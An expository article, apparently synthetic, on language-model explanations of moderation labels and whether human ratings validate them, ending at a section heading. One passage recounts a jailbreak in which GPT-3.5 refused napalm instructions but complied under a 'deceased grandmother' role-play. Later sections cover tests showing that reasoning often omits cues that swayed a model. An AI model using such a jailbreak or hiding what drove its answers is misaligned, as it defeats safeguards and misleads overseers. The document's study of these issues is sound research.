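# Explanations of content-moderation labels written by language models, and what human ratings can validate

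## Moderation labels and the explanations written for them

Content moderation means finding posts, images and other material that break the law or a service's rules, and acting on them. The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act counts both automated and human activity as moderation. The term covers removing a post, but also demoting it, cutting off the income from it or suspending an account. Much of the material is legal. Vargas Penagos (2024), in *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, uses the phrase "lawful but awful" for speech that many people find repugnant but that freedom of expression protects. On large platforms, according to Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, automatic systems usually remove at once whatever they flag with high confidence, and trained reviewers judge the rest, along with users' reports and appeals.

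A moderation label records a judgment about a piece of content as a category, such as "hateful" for a meme, "propagandistic" for a sentence in a news article, or "unsafe" for a request to a chatbot. Researchers collect thousands of labeled items into datasets, which developers use to train classifiers and count their errors.

The labels in a research dataset usually come from several people working under written guidelines. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network, and paid crowdworkers to classify them as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers had definitions and examples, and a trial round had narrowed the group from 621 to 253. Three workers judged each post, and the majority decided its label. All three chose different classes for 919 posts, which the researchers excluded from their analysis. Other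 projects add an expert stage. In *PropXplain* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), three annotators independently marked propaganda techniques in Arabic news paragraphs and tweets, and two experts then settled the conflicts. Models can also assign labels. Guard models, for example, classify prompts to AI systems and the systems' responses as safe or harmful.

Carefully produced labels can still be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose predictions differed from the recorded HateXplain labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with a background in hate speech detection reviewed these 597 posts and found 335 of the recorded labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about an identity group. They reviewed only these posts, so the result doesn't give an error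 rate for the whole dataset. If their judgement is right, though, at least 17% of the test posts have doubtful labels.

None of these procedures requires annotators to give a reason. One annotator may choose "hateful" because of a slur and another because of a veiled threat, and the dataset records the same label for both. Mathew and colleagues compared four earlier hate speech datasets, of 13,000 to 80,000 posts, and found that none included reasons. This is partly because choosing a category takes seconds, while writing out a reason takes much longer. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* that human-written explanations are hard to produce at the scale moderation requires.

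### Who wants the reasons

In the EU, a user whose post disappears has a legal claim to reasons. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the adopted text that the Council of the EU published, obliges hosting services to give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty applies whenever a service hides, demotes or removes content, stops payments, or suspends an account on the ground that the content is illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must contain at least:

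- the measure and, where relevant, its territorial scope and duration;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- any use of automated means in reaching it;
- the legal or contractual ground, with an explanation of why the content falls under it;
- the user's routes of redress.

It must also be specific enough for the user to use those routes effectively. The duty does not apply if the service has no contact details for the user or if the content is deceptive bulk advertising. Under Article 20, online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by automated means alone.

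A language model given the post and the rule can explain why the post falls under the rule, but it has no access to the facts the moderator relied on unless someone wrote them down.

Calabrese and colleagues asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each: a third with no explanation, a third with the text of the relevant policy rule, and a third with tags on the words that named the target and the kind of attack. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average decision time, without reducing accuracy. The rule text made no difference to speed, and 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. The best available model for producing the tags scored only about 53% on the standard F1 measure, so the researchers used human annotations instead and deliberately made a tenth of the explanations wrong. The experiment did not test free-text explanations written by a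 language model. Its result supports only explanations that are specific to the post and mostly right.

Running a large model on every post is expensive, so developers want to use its explanations to train a smaller one. Hasanain and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to give a label and a reason for news paragraphs and tweets. Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025), in *MemeIntel*, did the same for memes with a model of eleven billion parameters. Both teams needed thousands of explanations and judged writing them by hand too complex.

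### Reasons recorded by people

Before language models began writing explanations, researchers collected shorter forms of reasons from people, such as the highlights in HateXplain. Annotators marked the words or phrases in a hateful or offensive post that could justify its label, on average between five and six words out of 23. Normal posts have no highlights. Mathew and colleagues tried to send each post back to the people who had labelled it, but this was not always possible, so some highlights justify a label that someone else chose. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses the highlights as ground truth to test a new classifier.

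Highlighting can point to a slur, but it helps little when the offence lies in what a sentence implies. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". No single word in it is objectionable, but most listeners will infer that women are less qualified. Annotators wrote out two to four such implications for each group that an offensive post targeted, using simple patterns like "women are" plus an adjective. The collection covers 44,671 posts and about 34,000 pairings of a group with an implication. Sap and colleagues criticised the bare label "toxic" because models trained on it learn to associate certain dialects with toxicity, and because it does not help readers understand why a statement might do harm.

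Neither highlighted words nor implied statements fully explain a label. An implied statement gives a post's meaning but not the reason that meaning leads to the label. To fill this gap, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, used a template to turn HateXplain highlights and the implied statements from a similar dataset into sentences such as "it contains the following hateful words". A panel of 15 AI researchers did not accept 38.55% of the results as good explanations. The panel was small, and the stiff template may have contributed as much to this result as the annotations did. Still, explanations built from human annotations were not automatically a good standard.

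### Two ways for a model to produce an explanation

Kmainasi and colleagues write the two procedures as functions. Label-conditioned generation is f(item, label) = explanation, where the model receives the item and its label and returns a text that justifies the label. Joint prediction is g(item) = (label, explanation), where the model receives only the item and returns both the label and the explanation. Researchers use f to build the dataset and then train the smaller model to perform g.

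Both teams asked a model to explain an existing label. Kmainasi and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles images, that a human expert had already classified the meme, and told it not to change the classification. They asked it to explain "why these elements led the human to classify the image as hateful", though it had no record of the human's reasons. Hasanain and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 a prompt with a slot for the recorded label and asked it to explain in under 100 words why the paragraph is or is not propagandistic.

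In an invented example, three annotators vote "not hateful" on the post "Since the new family from abroad moved in, our whole stairwell smells of garlic", under a policy that defines hate speech as an attack on people for their origin. Given the post and that label, f might return: "The post complains about a cooking smell. It mentions that the neighbours come from abroad but does not insult them, deny them a right or call for action against them." If a hasty majority had voted "hateful" instead, f might return: "The post ties an unpleasant smell to a family's foreign origin, a familiar way of marking immigrants as unclean and unwelcome." Both explanations read well. The label is an input to f and the prompt forbids changing it, so f's output cannot indicate that the label is wrong.

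In joint prediction, the model receives only the post and produces both a label and an explanation. It might output "Label: not hateful", followed by an explanation much like the first text above. If it answered "hateful" instead, anyone could compare that with the annotators' label and count an error. The explanation would probably be just as fluent, but the mismatched label would be a warning sign, which f never provides.

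The two functions are nevertheless closer than the notation suggests. A language model writes from left to right, and in the output format of Hasanain and colleagues the label comes before the explanation. The probability of the pair, given the item, then factors as

p(label, explanation | item) = p(label | item) × p(explanation | item, label).

The last factor is again label-conditioned generation, but with the model's own label instead of the annotators'. The model writes its reasons after the label, so they cannot have influenced it.

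Wang and colleagues deliberately had GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, explain both why each of 100 tweets from HateXplain was hateful and why it was not. One tweet, which the annotators had not found hateful, suggested banning the Nazis before worrying about the tweeter's own posts. GPT-3 justified the label "hateful" by saying that the tweet played down the severity of Nazi ideology, and "non-hateful" by saying that it merely proposed banning Nazis first. Later models write better prose, so they can presumably defend either label better. Running f over the HateXplain test posts would produce many sound explanations, but also a justification for each of the 335 labels that the two reviewers found problematic.

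### References and what it would take to validate one

A reference explanation is one that researchers treat as correct and use to train a model or evaluate its explanations. Training makes the smaller model more likely to produce each word of the reference, so it reinforces bad reasons in the reference as much as good ones. After training, a program measures how similar the model's new explanation is to the reference for the same item. Hasanain and colleagues and the *MemeIntel* team both use BERTScore, which compares words through numerical representations of their meaning in context, so a paraphrase can score well. A high score means that the explanation is close to the reference, even if the reference is poor.

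Reference explanations are becoming a common part of annotation. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) lists them alongside labels and marked passages for the same Arabic and English news sentences. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) describes a training objective for meme models that covers explanation quality as well as label accuracy.

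Validating a reference means showing that it is fit to use as a training target and as a yardstick. For a training target, at least the label must be right, and the reasons given must be true of the item and support the label under the policy. For a yardstick, explanations closer to the reference must also be better than those further away. A reference could be fit for training but fail as a yardstick, for instance when a post is hateful for two separate reasons and the reference mentions only one.

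In practice, researchers ask people to rate the explanations, commonly for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Faithfulness here means a rater's impression of how well the text reflects the reasoning behind the label, which need not be the reasoning that produced it. Raters use a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers that in these studies runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). For clarity, the *MemeIntel* raters chose between "very unclear", "somewhat unclear", "neutral", "clear" and "very clear". Three people typically rate each explanation. If they give 5, 4 and 4, the explanation scores 4.33, and the dataset's score is the mean over all explanations. Averaging treats the step from "neutral" to "clear" as equal to the step from "clear" to "very clear", which the wording does not guarantee.

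The raters see the item, the label and the explanation together. In the meme study, Kmainasi and colleagues told them that they did not have to agree or disagree with the label to judge its explanation. This is a sensible way to separate the quality of an argument from the label it supports, but it also means that a rater could follow the guidelines exactly and give the highest scores to the explanation that presents the garlic post as an attack on immigrants.

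## The view that highly rated explanations can serve as references

*MemeIntel* and *PropXplain* both hold that researchers can treat an explanation as a reference if qualified people read it next to its item and label and rate it highly. *MemeIntel*, by Kmainasi and colleagues, lists among its findings that explanations from stronger models such as GPT-4o "can serve as gold-standard explanations for training smaller models". *PropXplain*, by Hasanain and colleagues, concludes that its explanations, which o1 wrote, "can serve as gold-standard references". The two teams share four members and are based at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. The University of Padova also took part in the work on propaganda, and the companies Blackbird.AI and APAVI.AI in the work on memes. Both papers appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

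The argument for this view divides the work between people and language models. Trained annotators have already chosen the label, so the dataset lacks only a written explanation of it. Language models write such explanations well when given the label, but they are less reliable at choosing it themselves. Without the labels, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on only about 58% of the Arabic propaganda test items and 65% of the English ones. Giving the model the label removes this source of error. People then check the explanations, which takes much less time than writing them.

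MemeXplain, the dataset that Kmainasi and colleagues built, contains 22,490 explanations with about 1.9 million words in total. If a person needed ten minutes to write each one (an assumption, not a figure from the paper), the writing would take about 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Three raters read each of 3,334 explanations, which would take about 330 hours at two minutes per reading. The team did not reuse another group's published explanations of hateful memes because they found them unnatural and thought they took too little account of the images.

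### Explaining memes with GPT-4o

MemeXplain adds explanations to two existing collections. ArMeme holds 5,725 Arabic memes from social media, which annotators had sorted into propaganda (1,388), not propaganda (3,764), not a meme (286) and other (287). The second, Hateful Memes, is in English, and Kmainasi and colleagues used 11,040 of its memes, 3,969 of them labeled "hateful". Its creators mixed real memes with artificial ones and selected them so that a classifier would need both the picture and the caption, so a useful explanation has to cover how the two work together.

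GPT-4o received each meme with its label but no examples of finished explanations. The team set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero so that others could reproduce the output. They prompted the model to first describe the objects, symbols, colours and composition, paraphrase any text in the image, and connect the two with the content that the label implied. The model then wrote an explanation of at most 100 words. The team chose this limit after trying several lengths, because earlier research had found that very short explanations were often ineffective and that readers were reluctant to read long ones.

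For the Arabic memes, GPT-4o wrote one explanation in Arabic, meant to preserve cultural nuances, and another in English, meant to help people who do not read Arabic. The Arabic explanations average 70 words and the English ones 94. The explanations for the hateful memes average 85 words.

The prompt for Hateful Memes seems to contain an oversight. The label is inserted near the beginning, but the later instructions refer to "the known hateful content", although 64% of these memes are labelled "not hateful". Kmainasi and colleagues print no other version of the prompt for this collection. The wording doesn't seem to have caused a problem for GPT-4o, at least in the example they discuss. That meme plays on a word that can mean a nationality or a species, and the reference explanation presents it as a joke that targets no group.

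### Explaining propaganda with o1

PropXplain covers text. Its Arabic part has 21,097 items, made up of paragraphs from 300 news agencies and about 5,700 tweets on the Israeli-Palestinian war from November 2023. Its English part has 6,015 sentences from 250 articles by 42 news sources. Annotators had found propaganda in 64% of the Arabic items and 27% of the English ones.

Hasanain and colleagues also tried GPT-4o first, with a variety of prompts. They then compared samples of explanations from GPT-4o and o1 in both languages, using the criteria from their main evaluation, and found o1's better on average. They had expected this because OpenAI designed o1 for complex reasoning, which they believed the task required. They did not report the sample sizes or scores. The meme team also described o1 as promising but had no access to it.

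The PropXplain prompt is much shorter than the one for memes. Besides the label, the word limit and the language, it contains one instruction: "Be very specific in this full explanation to the paragraph at hand." For propagandistic texts, the team also gave the model the passages that annotators had marked and the technique they had named in each, such as name-calling or appeals to fear.

This strengthens the case for PropXplain considerably. A marked passage with the note "name-calling" records much of the annotators' reason, and an explanation that cites the same passage and technique repeats something they noted. GPT-4o had no such notes for the memes.

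Texts without propaganda had nothing to mark, so o1 had to justify the label by what the text lacked. One such text quotes a speaker who recalls asking people for a half-billion-dollar bond. The reference explanation describes the text as an account of a personal experience, with no attempt to manipulate the audience or promote an agenda.

### The four criteria

Both teams gave their raters nearly identical guidelines for the four criteria. Each study had six raters, and three of them scored each explanation. The raters were native Arabic speakers with fluent English, a university degree and experience of similar work, and they rated the English material too. They were told in the guidelines that several human annotators had produced the label.

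In the PropXplain guidelines, Hasanain and colleagues define the criteria and the points on each scale as follows (in shortened form):

| | Informativeness | Clarity | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | How far the explanation gives relevant and meaningful information for understanding the reasoning behind the label | How clearly it conveys its meaning | How far it logically supports the label and appears reasonable given the text | How accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the label |
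| 1 | Not informative: no relevant details | Very unclear: confusing or vague | Not plausible at all: does not fit the label | Not faithful at all: unrelated to the label |
| 2 | Slightly informative: key details missing or unclear | Somewhat unclear: some ambiguous or poorly structured statements | Weakly plausible: some relevance, but weak or inconsistent | Weakly faithful: partly relevant, but much of it misleading or unjustified |
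| 3 | Moderately informative: some useful details, little depth | Neutral: may take effort to grasp | Moderately plausible: supports the label somewhat, with gaps or flaws | Moderately faithful: parts of the reasoning, mixed with unrelated or unnecessary points |
| 4 | Informative: a detailed and meaningful justification | Clear: easy to understand | Plausible: supports the label and is mostly reasonable | Faithful: fits the reasoning, with relevant and logical details |
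| 5 | Very informative: thorough, with strong supporting details | Very clear: precise and effortless to read | Highly plausible: fits the label fully and argues strongly for it | Highly faithful: reflects the correct reasoning fully, with nothing misleading |

Each definition comes with practical advice. Spelling mistakes, awkward wording and wrong translations lower the score for clarity. For plausibility, raters check that the explanation supports the assigned label, not the opposite one. A plausible explanation need not be absolutely correct, but it must not contain obvious contradictions. For faithfulness, any claim that the text implies something should come with the reasoning behind it. The PropXplain guidelines lack the sentence, given to the meme raters, that raters need not agree with the label.

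The explanation of the bond quotation shows how the criteria differ. A rater would probably give it a 5 for clarity, because it is a single readable sentence, and a high score for plausibility, because it supports the label. A 3 for informativeness would be defensible, because the explanation doesn't refer to the quotation's wording and would fit many other news quotations. To score faithfulness, the rater has to consider why the annotators chose "not propagandistic". They did so because they found no propaganda technique, which is close to the reason given in the explanation.

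### The scores and the argument from them

The table gives the average scores in both studies. Kmainasi and colleagues had the full test sets rated, except for the English explanations of Arabic memes, where they drew a random sample of 200 to save money. Hasanain and colleagues had both of their test sets rated in full.

| Explanations | Number rated | Faithfulness | Clarity | Plausibility | Informativeness |
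|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeXplain: Arabic memes, in Arabic | 1,134 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| MemeXplain: Arabic memes, in English | 200 | 3.91 | 4.50 | 3.81 | 4.13 |
| MemeXplain: hateful memes, in English | 2,000 | 4.01 | 4.18 | 4.04 | 4.10 |
| PropXplain: Arabic texts | 1,326 | 4.35 | 4.49 | 4.42 | 4.26 |
| PropXplain: English texts | 922 | 4.72 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.71 |

Eighteen of the twenty averages are above 4, the score at which the guidelines describe an explanation as informative, clear, plausible or faithful. Both teams also report strong agreement among the raters, so the high averages do not seem to hide large differences between generous and severe raters. Both teams cite Wang and colleagues' survey of GPT-3's explanations as further support.

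The lowest-scoring set is evidence that raters did not simply reward good prose, which language models produce easily. Raters gave the English explanations of Arabic memes 4.50 for clarity but only 3.81 for plausibility and 3.91 for faithfulness. Evidently, they could find an explanation well written and still have reservations about its argument.

The intended use of the explanations also supports this view. Kmainasi and colleagues want them to help users understand a system's decision, and Hasanain and colleagues hope to improve media literacy and help readers judge how far to trust a prediction. An explanation that careful readers find clear, informative and reasonable already achieves much of this, so asking such readers to rate it is a direct test of its usefulness.

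No instrument measures whether a meme is hateful, so researchers treat the annotators' verdict as correct when they train and test classifiers. A defender can argue that it would be odd to accept people's judgement of the label but reject their judgement of the explanation, especially when three people have scored each explanation on four separate scales.

The differences in ratings between the sets are harder to interpret than the generally high level. PropXplain's English explanations have the best scores for faithfulness, clarity and plausibility, but this may be partly because about 72% of the English test sentences are labelled "not propagandistic", compared with 39% of the Arabic test items. It is probably easier to explain convincingly that an ordinary sentence contains no manipulation than to show how a manipulative one works. Hasanain and colleagues do not report the scores by label,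 so readers cannot check whether this raised the English scores.

The gap between the two sets for Arabic memes is larger. GPT-4o's explanations of memes from the same collection scored 4.69 for plausibility when written in Arabic and 3.81 when written in English. Kmainasi and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they planned to have the rest of the English test explanations rated.

*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, a later paper by the team, includes an English reference for a meme that a reader might object to. In the upper half of the meme, someone in an American-flag headscarf tells his father that he is officially coming. In the lower half, a man in traditional Arab dress wishes his son a safe journey and says everyone is waiting for him. The explanation justifies the label "propaganda" by stating that the meme "manipulates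 cultural identity and familial sentiment", but it does not identify any opinion or action that the meme might be promoting. This explanation may not have been among the 200 that were rated, but a plausibility score of 3 would not be surprising.

### The authors' own reservations

Both teams are more cautious in their limitations sections, where they call the evaluation scores "preliminary". Kmainasi and colleagues write that they evaluated a small sample of each set and plan to evaluate a larger one. But they describe the annotation as covering two complete test sets, 3,134 memes in total, so the limitations section may date from an earlier stage of the work. Both teams also warn that such judgements are subjective and can introduce bias.

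Even on the fuller account of the evaluations, raters scored only about 15% of the explanations in MemeXplain and 8% of those in PropXplain, all from the test sets. They scored none of the 39,439 explanations in the training sets, which smaller models learn from.

The scores for the test explanations should be a reasonable estimate of the average quality of the training explanations, because the same model wrote both with the same prompt, and the items come from the same collections. They don't show which training explanations are bad, though, and neither team describes removing or rewriting even the test explanations that scored poorly.

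The comparison with labels supports the view less well here. Experts reviewed the annotations of the Arabic propaganda texts and could change them, but the explanations had no such second stage. An explanation that all three raters gave a 2 for plausibility would apparently have stayed in the dataset as a reference. The teams already had the scores, so they could easily have improved the dataset by removing or correcting such explanations.

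Later papers describe the explanations less cautiously. In *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) call the MemeXplain explanations "human-verified" and train a new model on those for the 8,500 training memes. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* uses the same term. For the Arabic memes, the researchers chose the English explanations, the lowest-scoring set, because earlier work had found that models are often more reliable in English. They summarise the original ratings as about 4 out of 5 and report no new ratings of these explanations.

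### Ratings of newer models

GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024. Hasanain and colleagues chose o1 because it was the most capable model at the time. Their pilot comparison suggests that a stronger model's explanations would score higher. No published study appears to have tested this by having people rate a newer model's reference explanations on the same four criteria.

The nearest equivalent is in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, where GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, wrote step-by-step reasoning about memes whose labels it already had. A smaller model then learned to produce similar reasoning before answering. Nine people rated 200 samples from each collection on the four criteria, with three raters per meme. Average ratings ranged from 4.63 to 4.67 for the hateful memes and from 4.28 to 4.55 for the Arabic ones.

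For the hateful memes, this is about half a point higher than GPT-4o's explanations scored. The improvement may come from the model, but several other things had changed. GPT-4.1 was given the group under attack and the type of attack as well as the label. Its texts were intermediate reasoning for use in training, not explanations for users. The team had also redefined faithfulness, at least for the two language models that scored the same material in place of people. Faithfulness now meant that the reasoning was grounded in what the meme visibly contains, whereas in the 2025 guidelines it concerned the reasoning behind the label. In the earlier paper on hateful memes alone, Kmainasi and colleagues relied entirely on those two models for ratings, and their overall averages were 4.63 and 4.36.

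*Explain the Flag* (2026) used different scales. Its 18 annotators rated explanations of hate speech from Anthropic's Claude and from a system based on Meta's Llama models. They gave one score for fluency and another for quality, which combined relevance, completeness and correctness. The two systems received similar scores. Both had to detect the hate speech themselves, so some of their explanations supported wrong classifications. The annotators gave these lower scores for quality, even where the writing was acceptable. They had also helped to create the evaluation dataset, so they presumably knew the texts and had opinions about the labels. The lower scores support the view that human ratings can detect bad explanations, but the conditions differed from those in the meme study, where raters could set aside their own opinion of the label.

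*HateXScore* (2026) tested whether an automatic measure of explanation quality agrees with human judgment. GPT-4o also wrote the 600 explanations of English and Chinese posts used in this test, and three experts with moderation experience assessed them.

In August 2026, the Qatar group's *ProBel* extended PropXplain by about 20,000 English items. Kmainasi and colleagues again used o1 to write the explanations. To save annotation costs, they did not run a new human evaluation and instead cited the group's 2025 study. Raters in that study scored 922 English explanations, and the English collection now has more than 25,000.

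## The view that ratings measure how convincing an explanation is

Proponents of a second view accept that the scores are high, but argue that the faithfulness score is just another measure of plausibility. In their view, a reader can tell whether an explanation is convincing, but not whether it gives the reasons that actually led to the decision.

The argument comes from research on explaining the decisions of language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If raters understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation, so they must be judging plausibility.

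Showing that an explanation is useful does not establish that it describes what the system relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on, but actually highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights will make better decisions.

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) apply the distinction to large language models and give two reasons to expect plausible explanations from them. The models learn to produce human-like answers from human writing, and developers then train them on the judgements of people who reward coherent responses. Neither step rewards the models for describing their own workings accurately.

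In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to produce napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. It complied when the user asked it to play a deceased grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, although the new request contained both words. They conclude that the first explanation was unfaithful. The example is suggestive at most, because the two words may have caused the refusal of the first request and the sentimental story may have outweighed them in the second.

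Kmainasi and colleagues cite this paper as a source for their four criteria, but it contains no rating scale for faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness.

### What the explanation could be faithful to

Both papers discuss models that explain their own decisions. In MemeXplain and PropXplain, people chose the labels and a model wrote the explanations, so it is less clear whether a faithful explanation would reflect the annotators' reasons, the written policy or the model's own computation.

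The annotators' reasons fit the guidelines best, since the guidelines describe a faithful explanation as true to "the actual reasoning used for classification". Nobody recorded that reasoning for the memes. Raters can only look at the meme and guess why someone might have chosen the label, as GPT-4o had to. If they reach the same answer as GPT-4o, the explanation is one that a reasonable person would expect, but the annotators may have had other reasons.

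PropXplain is a partial exception. Its annotators had made notes on passages and techniques, and a rater with those notes could have checked whether the explanation cited the same ones. That would have been a real but limited check of faithfulness to the annotators. But the rating screen, as Hasanain and colleagues describe it, contained only the paragraph, the label, the explanation, the guidelines and the four scales, so the raters apparently did not see the notes.

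It is easier to check an explanation against the written policy. *ConsisGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models, argues that a safety rationale must correctly apply an external policy as well as support the decision. A careful reader who has the policy can judge whether it does. The two Qatar teams' published guidelines do not define hate or propaganda, although the raters had done similar tasks and may have learned the definitions there. Even if an explanation applies the policy correctly, this shows only that there are good reasons for the label, and the annotators may have chosen it for other reasons.

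GPT-4o and o1 did not decide how to classify anything, because the prompt already contained the classification. A faithful account of how they reached their conclusion would have to start with that fact. Such an account would be useless to someone who wants to understand a meme, and raters could not check the rest of it.

Developers of guard models often use the same arrangement. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object that asking a model to justify the correct label encourages reasoning in support of a predetermined decision. Their model, ARBITER, learns from reasoning that starts with the user's prompt alone, makes separate cases for a safe and an unsafe reading, and then compares them. The correct label is used only during training, to determine which reading the model is trained to favor. ARBITER also lists the phrases it gives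 as the basis for each "unsafe" verdict, so the researchers can test whether the verdict depends on them.

### How far the two scales overlap

Under the guidelines, a plausible explanation should "align with the expected reasoning behind the label", while a faithful one should reflect "the reasoning behind the assigned label", later called the actual reasoning. This is the right distinction, but a rater who doesn't know the actual reasoning can only compare the explanation with the expected reasoning.

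The points on the two scales, listed in the table above, are just as similar. One difference is that irrelevant or misleading additions lower the faithfulness score. If an explanation argues well for the label and then adds a pointless remark about the meme's colours, a rater could reasonably give it 5 for plausibility and 3 for faithfulness. But this difference concerns relevance, which a reader can judge without knowing how anyone reached the decision.

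The ends of the faithfulness scale conflict with the ordinary meaning of "faithful". A score of 1 means that an explanation does not reflect "a valid reasoning process", and a 5 means that it reflects "the correct reasoning". Suppose an annotator skimmed the post about the smell of garlic, mistook it for a different post and clicked "hateful". "The annotator confused two posts" would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the label, but a rater would have to give it a very low score because confusing two posts is not valid reasoning.

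The average scores fit this reading. In the five sets of reference explanations, faithfulness and plausibility differ by 0.01 to 0.10 points. This alone is weak evidence, because all four averages are close together in most of the sets. The English explanations of Arabic memes are more informative, because their plausibility and faithfulness scores both fell well below their clarity score.

Kmainasi and colleagues also had raters score a sample of 100 explanations from their own trained model. For the Arabic memes, informativeness averaged only 4.15, but faithfulness and plausibility were again close, at 4.63 and 4.56. Raters evidently distinguished clarity and informativeness from the other criteria, but the averages don't similarly show that they distinguished faithfulness from plausibility. Similar averages can hide differences between individual explanations, so a correlation between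 the two scores across explanations would be better evidence. Neither team reports this correlation, although both have the data to calculate it.

### Testing faithfulness without raters

Researchers can test some explanations by changing the input and checking whether the label and the explanation change together. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind from 2023. A model classifies a text and explains its answer. The researchers then insert a word and run the model again. If the label changes, the new explanation should mention the inserted word.

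One of their examples describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model assigned a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text leaves this open. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that it does follow. Its explanation for the new answer was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the added word. A rater who saw only the second run could find this explanation quite plausible.

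Let I be 1 if an insertion changes the label and 0 if it does not, and let E be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it does not. The original test then scores a model by the share of label-changing insertions that its explanations mention:

score = (sum of E × I) / (sum of I).

A model can get a perfect score by copying the entire input into every explanation. To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues also count how often explanations mention insertions that did not change the label. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 insertions change the label, and that the explanations mention 60 of these and 90 of the other 900. The rates are 60% and 10%, so a mention is some evidence that the insertion changed the label. A model that copies everything would mention 100% of both groups, so its mentions would not help a reader tell which insertions changed the label.

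Siegel and colleagues combine these rates, across shorter and longer explanations, into a measure that runs from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1 for perfect ones. They studied 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. But the tasks required only common sense, and they point out that for an accurate model, plausible and faithful explanations probably don't conflict on such tasks.

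This is more of a problem in moderation, because a classifier may react to a dialect or to the mere mention of a group. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts in the input instead of single words. On a social-bias task, they found explanations that did not reveal the influence of that bias.

Another kind of test adds a cue to the question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They then add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a randomly chosen option that the model had not picked. If the model switches to B, the cue presumably influenced it, and a second model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges this.

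*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The cue influenced 10,276 responses, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The rate varied from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the method used to identify acknowledgements. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, it was 81.0% with the main judge, a Claude Sonnet model, and 71.9% with a second procedure. Reasoning that leaves out a cue may also be accurate in everything it mentions, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that it can still be faithful.

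Neither test suits label-conditioned explanations. Changing the meme cannot change the label, because the researchers supply it. The label is in effect a planted cue, and a very strong one, because the prompt forbids the model to question it. As described above, GPT-3 defended either label for the same tweet, which shows how much such a cue can influence an explanation. Under the planted-cue test, a reference explanation is unfaithful to the model that wrote it if it does not mention that the label was supplied.

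The tests suit the smaller models that learn to produce a label and an explanation together, but neither Qatar team reports using them. They would be worth running even on a model that reaches its verdict before writing any reasoning, as some guard models do according to *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026). Siegel and colleagues note that an explanation written after the decision cannot have influenced it but may still describe it accurately.

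A comparison with human references cannot replace these tests. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured agreement with people and faithfulness separately. To measure agreement, they asked models which words supported the correct label and compared the answers with the words people had highlighted. To measure faithfulness, they asked which words supported the model's own prediction, masked those words and checked whether the prediction changed. On one task, further training made Llama-3-8B a much better classifier, but its overlap with the human highlights fell from 43% to 30%.

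MemeXplain has reference explanations only for the correct labels. When the trained model wrongly labelled the meme with the pun on nationality and species as hateful, its explanation scored 0.63 on BERTScore against a reference explaining why the meme was not hateful. An explanation of a meme that the model had classified correctly scored 0.87. The score of 0.63 would be much the same whether or not the explanation revealed why the model made its mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels in tests of faithfulness because a faithful explanation should account for wrong decisions too.

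### The objection that these tests measure self-consistency

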